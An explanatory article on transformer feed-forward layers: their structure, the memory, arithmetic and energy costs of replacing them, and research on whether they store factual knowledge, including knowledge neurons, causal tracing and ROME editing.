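# Replacing the feed-forward layers of transformers: what it saves and what it costs

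## What does a feed-forward layer compute, and what counts as replacing it?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its basic layout, which has changed little since, is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens. The feed-forward layer, often called an MLP or FFN, works on one token at a time. The feed-forward layers usually hold most of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so many researchers have tried to shrink them, skip parts of them or do without them.

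### One block, step by step

The model starts by looking up a vector of d numbers for each token, where d is the model width, which was 512 in the original transformer and is in the thousands in large models now. Every layer then adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Because layers only add to the stream, a layer can remove what an earlier layer added only by adding its negative.

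In the attention layer, multiplication by learned matrices turns each token's vector into three others: a query, a key and a value. The layer scores the token's query against the keys of that token and of every earlier one. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q · Kᵀ / √d_k) · V

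Here d_k is the length of a key. By this route a pronoun's vector can pick up information about the noun it stands for.

The feed-forward layer comes next. It takes the vector x of a single token and adds FFN(x) to it, so the stream goes from x to x + FFN(x). All positions in the text share the layer's weights, but each block has its own set. After the last block the model scores the final vector against every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Since layers only ever add to the stream, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, could treat each feed-forward output as an update to those vocabulary scores. (Real models also rescale the vector around each layer, and some add constant offsets called biases. Papers often leave both out of the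 formulas.)

### Two matrices, or three

The classic feed-forward layer is two matrices with a simple function between them:

FFN(x) = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x)

W₁ expands the d numbers of x into a longer list, whose length is the hidden width. Each position in that list is a neuron. The function σ acts on each neuron separately, and W₂ maps the result back to d numbers. Vaswani and colleagues used a hidden width of 2,048 and, for σ, the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Without σ, the two matrices would multiply out into a single d-by-d matrix, and the extra width would add nothing.

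Most current models use a gated version with three matrices, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested under the name SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x) )

The sign ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so one branch scales the other, neuron by neuron. SiLU(z) is z times a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z, so it is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for very negative ones. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 use this layer, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

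A third matrix makes the layer 50% larger if the hidden width stays the same. In a model of width 768, Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, so that both versions of the layer have 4,718,592 weights (2 × 768 × 3,072 = 3 × 768 × 2,048). On a task of filling in missing stretches of text, the prediction error fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain.

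### Keys and values

The classic formula has a second form that gives the same output, and many later designs start from it. Let kᵢ be row i of W₁ and vᵢ column i of W₂. Then

FFN(x) = σ(k₁ · x) v₁ + σ(k₂ · x) v₂ + σ(k₃ · x) v₃ + …

with one term per neuron. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value. The dot product of x with a key measures how well the token's vector matches that key, and the match decides how much of the value goes into the stream.

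Suppose a model of width 2 has three ReLU neurons and processes two tokens, A with x = (2, 1) and B with x = (−1, 2).

| Neuron | Key | Value | Match for A | Match for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1, becomes 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 1 | −3, becomes 0 |

For A the output is 3 × (0.5, 0) + 1 × (0, 2) = (1.5, 2), and the stream moves from (2, 1) to (3.5, 3). For B the output is 1 × (0.5, 0) + 3 × (−1, 1) = (−2.5, 3), and the stream moves to (−3.5, 5). Neuron 2 contributes nothing to A, so a program could skip its value for that token without changing the output. It would still need the key, or a guess that takes less computation, to determine that the match was negative. In the language model that Geva and colleagues examined, which had 4,096 neurons per layer, a typical input left between 50% and 90% of them at zero.

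SwiGLU fits the same scheme, except that each value is multiplied by the product of two matches, one against a row of W_gate and one against a row of W_up (*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, 2026). SiLU almost never returns exactly zero, so skipping a SwiGLU neuron normally changes the output a little.

The feed-forward layer closely resembles attention. *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "attention over parameters". The keys and values are fixed weights instead of vectors computed from the text, and a function on each neuron replaces softmax. This description follows from the layer's algebra and holds for any weights, so experiments are needed to determine whether a trained model's values encode facts about the world.

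### What a replacement is

In the narrow sense, a replacement is a drop-in module that takes d numbers, returns d numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models* (Dhurandhar, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such module. The literature also covers looser cases, such as deleting the layer and using its parameter budget for extra attention layers, or computing only a few of its neurons. The timing of the swap also matters. If the new design is there from the start of training, all the other weights adapt to it, whereas a module put into a trained model has to imitate the old layer closely enough that the remaining layers still work.

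### Measuring quality and cost

The usual measure of quality is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over all tokens of a test text and measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39 nats. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats raises the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average. In Shazeer's experiment, the loss fell from 1.677 to 1.636, which lowered perplexity from 5.35 to 5.13. This is a modest gain, but it required no additional parameters or arithmetic.

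Savings are harder to assess, because a replacement may reduce the stored parameters, arithmetic, fast memory or time a model needs, and reducing one does not guarantee reducing the others.

A model's stored parameters are all the weights in its file. At 16 bits each, 70 billion of them take 140 GB. Its activated parameters are the ones it uses to process a single token, and in some designs these are far fewer. For example, *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) describes a layer with 64 small networks, called experts, of which two run for each token. Adding experts to such a layer increases the number of stored parameters but barely changes the number of activated ones.

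Arithmetic is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each weight normally requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so Shazeer's layers, with 4.7 million weights, require about 9.4 million FLOPs per token. Some authors count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which halves the total, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same convention.

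Fast memory is the scarce memory attached to the processor. The amount a model uses doesn't depend only on its parameter count, because a program can keep weights on disk until they are needed (offloading), and intermediate results also take up room. Zhang and colleagues cut peak GPU memory by a factor of three to five with a model about the same size as the baseline, by never writing the large hidden vectors to the GPU's main memory. The speed-up was at most 1.08 times.

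Then there is time, which users notice most and which FLOPs predict badly. When a model writes text for one user, the chip has to read every activated weight from memory for each new token, so for a 70-billion-parameter model without experts *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) arrives at the full 140 GB per token. In the formula of *LazyWeights* (2026),

time per token ≈ max(bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth, arithmetic time) + time to fetch from storage

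where memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads stored weights, and the last term applies only if the model does not fit in memory. Suppose a chip reads 2,000 GB and performs 500 trillion operations per second. Reading takes 70 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.3. A replacement that halves the arithmetic but reads the same bytes saves nothing here. Serving many users at once changes the picture, because one read of the feed-forward weights then serves the whole batch; at large batch sizes the layer's speed depends on arithmetic after all, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

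Speed does not depend on FLOPs alone. In *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026), a better-written program for the same SwiGLU layer raised throughput by up to 13.2% on one type of GPU without removing any FLOPs. Dhurandhar and colleagues removed about a third of the parameters and FLOPs from two models, but training throughput rose by about 30% in the Llama version and only 4% in the GPT-2 version. The two runs also differed in training software and number of GPUs, so the model design alone may not explain the gap. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026), a replication study on the convolutional layers of image models, also found that running time did not always rise in proportion to FLOPs.

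### What "no accuracy loss" leaves out

Papers on replacements often report a saving "without accuracy loss". To interpret that claim, the reader needs to know what the new model was compared with. A matched comparison tests two designs with one quantity held equal: parameters, FLOPs, depth (the number of blocks) or measured time. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows that each choice can mislead. Matching parameters is unfair to mixture-of-experts models, which are designed to store many weights and use few at a time. Matching FLOPs can severely weaken the baseline. In one published comparison, it reduced the standard model to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while the new design had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. Measured time depends on the chip and on how much effort went into optimizing each program.

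Whether a new design counts as a saving can depend on whether we compare file size or arithmetic. For example, a design that uses each of its weights twice per token could have a smaller file than the original layer but do more arithmetic.

| Model | Stored parameters | FLOPs per token | Time per token | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 100 million | 400 million | 8 ms | 2.00 |
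| Standard, equal parameters | 100 million | 200 million | 5 ms | 2.02 |
| Standard, equal time | 160 million | 320 million | 8 ms | 1.94 |
| Standard, equal FLOPs | 200 million | 400 million | 10 ms | 1.90 |

The replacement's loss is 0.02 nats lower than that of a standard model of the same size, so its inventors could truthfully claim that it doesn't reduce accuracy. But its loss is 0.06 nats higher than that of the standard model that also takes 8 milliseconds, and 0.10 nats higher than that of the standard model with equal FLOPs. Someone whose device has room for only 100 million weights might reasonably choose the replacement, but someone who pays for computing time should not.

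In real models, the measured penalty also depends on what is held equal. In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) removed the feed-forward layers and found a penalty that ranged from 0.47 nats at equal depth to about 0.006 nats at equal parameters. They report every matching because "No single matching is the fair one". Dehghani and colleagues similarly advise publishing all the cost measures and claiming no more than the tested set-up supports.

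The data and tasks matter as much. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens may be easy to predict from the text before them. The hypothetical replacement could keep its 0.02-nat lead in loss and still answer only 30% of quiz questions correctly, against 36% for the standard model of equal size, if the quiz tests parametric recall (answering from what the weights hold, with no help from the prompt) and the test text seldom does. A replacement can also gain on one ordinary benchmark and lose on another. The slimmed Llama model of Dhurandhar and colleagues scored slightly above the original on science questions (0.944 against 0.941) and below it on yes-or-no reading questions (0.668 against 0.691).

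### The families of replacement

The most drastic option is to remove the feed-forward layers, usually adding attention layers to compensate. Milder designs keep the layer but make it smaller or give its matrices a structure that needs less memory or computation. Some researchers instead replace or remove the layers of a model that is already trained. Methods such as *Prox* (2026) keep all the weights and compute only the neurons that seem to matter for the current token. A mixture of experts splits the layer into many small networks, and a router picks a few for each token. Product-key memory implements the key-value form literally, as a very large table of learned vectors, and searches it quickly by matching the two halves of a query separately. An n-gram table needs no search, because a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into the number of the row to look up.

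## Why do feed-forward layers take most of a transformer's memory and arithmetic?

All of these designs target the feed-forward layer because it has the largest matrices in the block. In the classic layout it holds twice as many weights as the attention layer, and in many current models more than four times as many. Its share of the arithmetic is just as large when the text is short. Attention takes a larger share on long texts or when a server answers many users at once, so the maximum saving from replacing the feed-forward layer depends on the workload.

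### Two thirds of the weights, or more

The classic attention layer has four d × d matrices, which hold 4d² weights in total. Three produce the queries, keys and values, and the fourth maps the result back into the residual stream. Real attention layers divide the d numbers among several heads, which score the earlier tokens separately, but this doesn't change the size of the matrices. The classic feed-forward layer has a hidden width of 4d, so its two matrices, W₁ (4d × d) and W₂ (d × 4d), hold 8d² weights in total. That is two thirds of the block's 12d² weights.

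The feed-forward layers' share of the whole model is a little lower, because the model also stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary. OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta with a width of 2,048 and 24 blocks, has 805 million feed-forward weights out of about 1.3 billion, or 61%. *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the feed-forward layers of GPT-style models with trees of neurons, in which each token uses only one path per tree. With 99% of the feed-forward layer idle, 61% of the whole model was idle. If attention stays as it is, removing all the feed-forward work in such a model would still leave the other 39%.

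Newer models have smaller attention layers. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the key and value matrices become narrower. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has a width of 8,192, a hidden width of 28,672 (3.5d), 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Its key and value matrices are therefore an eighth of the usual size:

- attention: d² + d²/8 + d²/8 + d² = 2.25d²
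- feed-forward (three matrices of 3.5d × d): 10.5d²

In each block, the feed-forward layer holds 705 million weights, or 82%, and attention holds 151 million. Across all 80 blocks, the feed-forward layers hold 56.4 billion weights and attention holds 12.1 billion. The vocabulary tables hold the remaining 2.1 billion. The feed-forward share is above two thirds mostly because attention heads share keys and values. With full-size key and value matrices, the share would be 72%, which is above 67% only because Llama's feed-forward layer is larger than the classic one.

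Feed-forward layers hold an even larger share of the parameters in mixtures of experts. Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose experts hold about 97% of the backbone's parameters. The model activates 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token.

### Where attention overtakes in arithmetic

Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition (a multiply-add) per token. Attention also does arithmetic that involves no weights, so its share of the arithmetic is larger than its share of the weights. To process one token with n tokens in its context, the attention layer multiplies the query with n keys, which takes n × d multiply-adds over all the heads. Averaging the n values takes another n × d. These extra 2 × n × d multiply-adds per token grow with the length of the text, while the feed-forward layer does the same amount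 of work for every token.

In the classic block the two layers do equal arithmetic when

4d² + 2nd = 8d², so n = 2d

In the original transformer, with d = 512, attention takes as much arithmetic as the feed-forward layer at only 1,024 tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two are equal when 2.25d² + 2·n·d = 10.5d², so n = 4.125d, or about 34,000 tokens. Sharing key heads doesn't reduce the 2·n·d term, because every query head still scores every token.

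| Block | Feed-forward weights | Attention weights | Feed-forward share | Equal arithmetic at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, hidden width 4d | 8d² | 4d² | 67% | 2d tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B (d = 4,096) | 10.5d² | 2.5d² | 81% | 16,384 tokens |
| Llama 3.1 70B (d = 8,192) | 10.5d² | 2.25d² | 82% | 33,792 tokens |

The lengths in the table are for a single token that attends to n others. Across a whole prompt, the average token attends to only half the prompt, because early tokens have few tokens before them. If the program skips the scores for later tokens, as fast attention programs do, attention and the feed-forward layers use equal arithmetic over the whole prompt at twice the length in the table, or about 68,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 70B.

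A mixture of experts reaches the crossover much earlier because it uses few of its feed-forward weights for each token. This helps explain why Qwen Team says attention over the whole context takes the most computation when the model reads prompts, even though nearly all of its stored weights are in experts.

### What training has to keep

Besides the weights, training has to store intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses to calculate how each weight affected the loss. For a gated layer of hidden width h, a straightforward program stores three lists of h numbers per token: the outputs of W_gate and W_up, and their product. The layer's three matrices hold 3hd weights, so once a batch contains d tokens, these hidden activations take up as much memory as the layer's weights at the same precision. For Llama 3.1 70B this happens at 8,192 tokens, where the activations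 of all 80 feed-forward layers come to about 113 GB at 16 bits.

A common remedy is to discard the activations and recompute them during the backward pass, which requires extra arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues' program can keep the activations out of the GPU's main memory. It splits the neurons into blocks that fit in on-chip memory and adds each block's contribution to the output before starting the next. Memory use then grows with d times the number of tokens instead of (h + d) times that number. With their hidden width of about 2.7d, this is a 3.7-fold reduction, which is consistent with the threefold to fivefold cut in peak memory they measured.

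Activation memory hardly matters when a trained model generates text. One token's hidden activations in each feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 70B take 57 KB, and the program can discard them as soon as the layer is finished.

### Reading a prompt and generating an answer

A server handles a request in two phases. Prefill processes all the prompt's tokens together, and decode then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. The arithmetic per token is about the same in both phases, but many more tokens share each reading of the weights in prefill than in decode.

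A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and needs two FLOPs per token. The chip therefore does one FLOP per byte if it reads the weight for a single token, and 1,000 if it reads the weight once for 1,000 prompt tokens. NVIDIA's H100 can perform up to 989 trillion FLOPs per second at 16 bits, according to *SLIM* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2026). It can read about 3.13 trillion bytes per second, according to *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (Pandey, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), so it can do 316 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. Arithmetic limits the chip's speed only when each byte read is used for more FLOPs than that. Otherwise, reading memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

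*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured the feed-forward work in Llama-3-8B on NVIDIA A100s at about 95 FLOPs per byte during prefill and about 8 during decode. This drop makes decode much slower per token. With Qwen2.5-32B on one A100, a 4,096-token prompt took 1.24 seconds, or 0.3 milliseconds per token, while each generated token took 45 milliseconds.

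It follows that a replacement with fewer FLOPs mainly speeds up prompts, and a replacement that reads fewer bytes mainly speeds up answers.

### A speed limit from memory bandwidth

Suppose that Llama 3.1 70B, stored at 16 bits, runs on a single NVIDIA GB300 and writes for one user. For each new token the chip has to read

- 112.7 GB of feed-forward weights
- 24.2 GB of attention weights
- 2.1 GB for the matrix that scores the vocabulary

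The model reads 139 GB of weights for each token, including only one row of the input vocabulary table. NVIDIA publishes a bandwidth of 8 TB per second for this chip, so reading the weights takes at least 17.4 milliseconds and the model can generate at most about 57 tokens per second. With the 7.4 TB per second that Pandey and colleagues use for the same chip, the limit is 53.

Reading the feed-forward weights takes 14 of the 17.4 milliseconds. If a replacement needed half as many bytes, the limit would rise to 97 tokens per second. If it needed none, the limit would be about 300, because the attention weights and the vocabulary matrix would still take 3.3 milliseconds to read.

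Real systems run somewhat below such limits. Qwen2.5-32B takes up 64 GB at 16 bits, and NVIDIA rates the A100's memory bandwidth at about 2 TB per second, which gives a limit of 31 tokens per second. Wang and colleagues measured 22 tokens per second.

The limit applies to each step, and a whole batch shares one reading of the weights, so a batch of 16 requests on the GB300 would raise the limit to 16 tokens per 17.4 milliseconds. Attention also involves some work that the requests in a batch cannot share in this way.

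### What the key-value cache changes

When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them, and it reads the whole cache at each step. In Llama 3.1 70B, each token adds a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each of 8 heads in each of 80 blocks. That is 163,840 numbers, or 328 KB at 16 bits. At the model's maximum context of 131,072 tokens, the cache takes 43 GB.

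Each request in a batch has its own cache. The next table gives the bytes that Llama 3.1 70B reads per step, excluding the vocabulary matrix. The last column gives the largest speed-up that replacing the feed-forward layers could bring if the time per step depended only on reading memory.

| Requests × tokens in each | Feed-forward weights | Attention weights | Cache | Feed-forward share | Largest speed-up |
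|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 112.7 GB | 24.2 GB | 0.3 GB | 82% | 5.6 times |
| 1 × 131,072 | 112.7 GB | 24.2 GB | 42.9 GB | 63% | 2.7 times |
| 8 × 131,072 | 112.7 GB | 24.2 GB | 343.6 GB | 23% | 1.3 times |

For a single request, attention needs as many bytes as the feed-forward layer only at about 270,000 tokens. That is eight times the length at which the two need equal arithmetic, because sharing key-value heads divides attention's bytes by eight but doesn't reduce its arithmetic. In a batch, the tokens of all the requests add up, so 32 requests of about 8,500 tokens each are enough for attention to need as many bytes as the feed-forward layer.

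Attention and feed-forward layers scale so differently that some providers may prefer to run them on different machines. *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026) analyses systems that do this. In its formulas, attention time grows linearly with the total number of cached tokens, and feed-forward time grows linearly with the number of requests.

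Weights also take up memory that could hold the cache. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on four 24 GB GPUs, where memory limited how many problems the model could work on at once. Removing a quarter of the experts, from 512 to 384 per layer, increased the cache's capacity from 0.55 million to 1.39 million tokens. Each token still passed through as many experts as before. A smaller stored feed-forward layer can therefore help a busy server even if it saves no arithmetic, provided that the model remains good enough without the missing weights.

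### Measured time and energy

Measured running times broadly agree with the counts, but attention often overtakes the feed-forward layers at shorter contexts than the arithmetic suggests. Wang and colleagues found that the two together take 94% to 96% of the running time. With contexts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, the feed-forward layers took longer than attention during prefill in both the 8-billion-parameter and the 32-billion-parameter model. During decode, they still took longer in the larger model, but attention took longer in the smaller one, although by arithmetic alone it should not have done so before 16,384 tokens.

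Recasens and colleagues profiled Mistral-7B, whose blocks have the same dimensions as those of Llama 3.1 8B, on an H100. Attention became the largest part of decode time at batch sizes above 64. Cache reads are the likely reason, since the chip was using close to 80% of its memory bandwidth while its matrix arithmetic units were active less than 30% of the time. By byte count, attention in this model should overtake the feed-forward layers at 65,536 cached tokens in total, or 128 requests of 512 tokens. If the profiled requests were also 512 tokens long, as in the paper's other batch-size tests, this estimate is within a factor of about two of the measurement.

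Larger batches did not help the attention step, because each request has its own cache to read. Mistral-7B has four query heads for each key-value head, so at 16 bits the attention step should do 4 FLOPs per byte of cache, whatever the batch size or text length. Recasens and colleagues measured between 3.8 and 4.0 in every configuration. The chip needs roughly 80 times as much work per byte as this to keep its arithmetic units busy.

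Model size matters too. Pandey and colleagues calculated how much of each decode step on H100s goes to attention as prompts grow from 1,024 tokens to as many as 65,536:

| Model | Attention's share, shortest prompts | Attention's share, longest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 17% |

These shares come from formulas, which predicted measured decode-step times on H100s with an average error of 9.4%. The largest model reads far more weights for each cached token, so weights make up most of what it reads even with long prompts. Replacing the feed-forward layers can therefore help most in very large models, and rather little in an 8B model on a busy server.

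The balance can also differ on older hardware. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) reports that the experts took 47% of the time for a 947-token prompt but only about a quarter of the time for generating text. Much of the remaining generation time went to reading other weights from the computer's ordinary memory.

Energy is harder to divide between layers, because power meters measure the whole chip. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula with four coefficients to measurements of 13 models on H100s, with an average error of 12%. The formula separates the energy for processing the prompt, the energy for reading the cache, and a fixed amount of energy per generated token. For Llama 3.1 8B with 512 input and 512 output tokens, the shares were about 26%, 38% and 36%. The paper attributes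 the fixed amount to the feed-forward network, but 36% is only a rough estimate of that network's share, because the fixed amount must also include the attention layer's own matrices and general overhead, and the feed-forward layers also use some of the prompt energy.

The formula gives a different result for AI agents, which often work with very long prompts. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues take 68,000 tokens as a typical length and estimate that such a request needs 13 times the energy of an ordinary one. If the server has already cached the prompt's keys and values, the prompt takes 93% less energy, and reading the cache accounts for 86% of what remains. Their measurements stopped at 4,096 input and 4,096 output tokens, so the estimate for agents extrapolates far beyond the data.

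*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which models the energy use of a 32-billion-parameter model, seems to contradict the bandwidth argument. In its breakdown, arithmetic dominates for short and moderate answers, the energy for cache reads grows with length, and the energy for reading weights is negligible. That is plausible if many requests share each read of the weights, but doubtful for a single user. A rougher version of Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' formula puts the energy at 1.9 picojoules per FLOP and 4.3 picojoules per number moved to or from memory. Using one weight for one token would then take 3.7 picojoules for arithmetic and 4.3 for reading. With 100 requests in the batch, reading the weights would add only about 1% to the arithmetic energy.

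## Do feed-forward layers hold a model's factual knowledge?

In GPT-type models, feed-forward layers seem to store most of the facts. Attention layers can store facts too, and in at least one family of models they may store more than feed-forward layers do. Most of the evidence comes from models that are old and small by current standards. It suggests that a model's capacity for facts depends mainly on its total number of parameters, and much less on which layers hold those parameters or how many the model uses for each token.

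### What the keys and values respond to

Geva and colleagues tested whether people could interpret the keys and values of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They picked 160 of its 65,536 neurons at random and collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that best matched each neuron's key. Graduate students then looked for patterns in each set.

The students found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6 per key. One key in layer 1 matched text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 16 matched text about TV shows. The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly of wording, and patterns of meaning became more common in higher layers.

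The values were harder to interpret. Geva's team scored each value against the whole vocabulary, as the model does with its final vector, and checked whether the top token was the word that came next in the key's best-matching example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but they matched up to 3.5% of the time in the higher layers. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004%, so values in those layers carry information about the next word, though a single value seldom predicts it. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction was a token that none of its individual values ranked first.

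Later work mostly supports the finding that the neurons are readable. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) cites a 2022 study which found that values often encode concepts people can recognise. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds the neurons almost as readable as sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split a model's activations into readable parts.

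Still, a neuron that responds to TV shows detects a pattern of language use, which is very different from storing a fact such as the name of Ireland's capital. Observing a neuron also shows only what correlates with its activity. To find out whether the model needs the neuron, researchers have to change the neuron.

### Switching off a few neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for neurons tied to individual facts in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. They tested 27,738 facts, each phrased several ways, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each phrasing, they raised each neuron from zero to its normal activation in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded. They kept the neurons that scored highly across most phrasings of the same fact, which left about four of BERT's 36,864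 feed-forward neurons per fact.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons that were merely very active changed the probability by less than 1.5%. Overwriting the values of a fact's neurons to swap one answer for another made the new answer the model's top choice in 34% of cases, compared with none for random neurons.

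A 29% drop leaves most of the probability in place, so four neurons cannot hold a whole fact. The search also covered only feed-forward neurons, so it could not have found anything in the attention layers.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. They tested the choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. Suppressing the plural neuron made words such as "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which is not a plural word but often appears with plural nouns. The neuron seemed to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing such neurons changed which word the model chose in at most 5.2% of sentences. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which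 they don't count as knowledge.

This objection matters less if the goal is to replace the layer. Even if "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" is only a token pattern, a model that loses the pattern will still complete the sentence incorrectly.

### Tracing a fact through the model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, which can compare feed-forward and attention layers on the same facts. It takes three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

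1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the program saves every intermediate vector.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model will then probably fail to answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, the program adds the noise again but puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and lets the model continue from there.

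The more of the probability of "Seattle" comes back in the restored run, the more that vector matters to the answer.

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the whole layer-15 vector at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward layer's contribution at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring only an attention layer's brought back 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

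Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model look up properties of the subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention layers later carry the answer to the end of the prompt. They also based this on finding that restoring a vector in one of the lowest layers lost its effect when they held the later feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values, but not when they did the same to the attention outputs.

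They then tried to write new facts into a single feed-forward layer with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In the classic layer, let a = σ(W₁ · x) be the list of neuron activations, so that the output is W₂ · a. Let k be the activations at the last token of "Space Needle", and v an output that would make the model answer "Paris". ROME replaces W₂ with

W₂ + (v − W₂ · k) uᵀ, where u · k = 1

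so the new matrix maps k exactly to v. For any other activations a, the output shifts by (v − W₂ · k) multiplied by u · a. ROME therefore chooses u, with the help of activation statistics from Wikipedia text, so that u · a stays small for everything else.

The three-neuron layer from the first section shows why the choice of u matters. Token A has activations (3, 0, 1) and output (1.5, 2). Suppose we want to change A's output to (0, 4). The vector u = (0.3, 0, 0.1) produces this change, since u · k = 1. But token B has activations (1, 3, 0), so u · a = 0.3, and B's output would shift by (−0.45, 0.6). With u = (0.3, −0.1, 0.1), A still gets its new output, and B's output does not change.

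On 7,500 invented facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the edited GPT-2 XL always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. When the prompt was paraphrased, it did so 96% of the time. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75% of the time, down from 78% before the edit.

### Edits work where tracing finds nothing

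If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet ROME edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer they tried except the last achieved more than 96%.

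At layer 6, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Results were similar for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing a fact instead of changing it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model adds in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If they are right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the fact was there before. That removes much of the support that ROME seemed to give the tracing results, though those results still measure which vectors carry the information. Hase's team traced only feed-forward layers, so their experiment doesn't test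 how facts divide between feed-forward and attention layers.

The edits are also shallower than their scores suggest. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". After an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that ROME changes a fact in one direction only. The more serious problem for their account is that the clear division between feed-forward and attention layers disappeared when Niu's team traced grammatical prompts, and many factual prompts didn't show it either.

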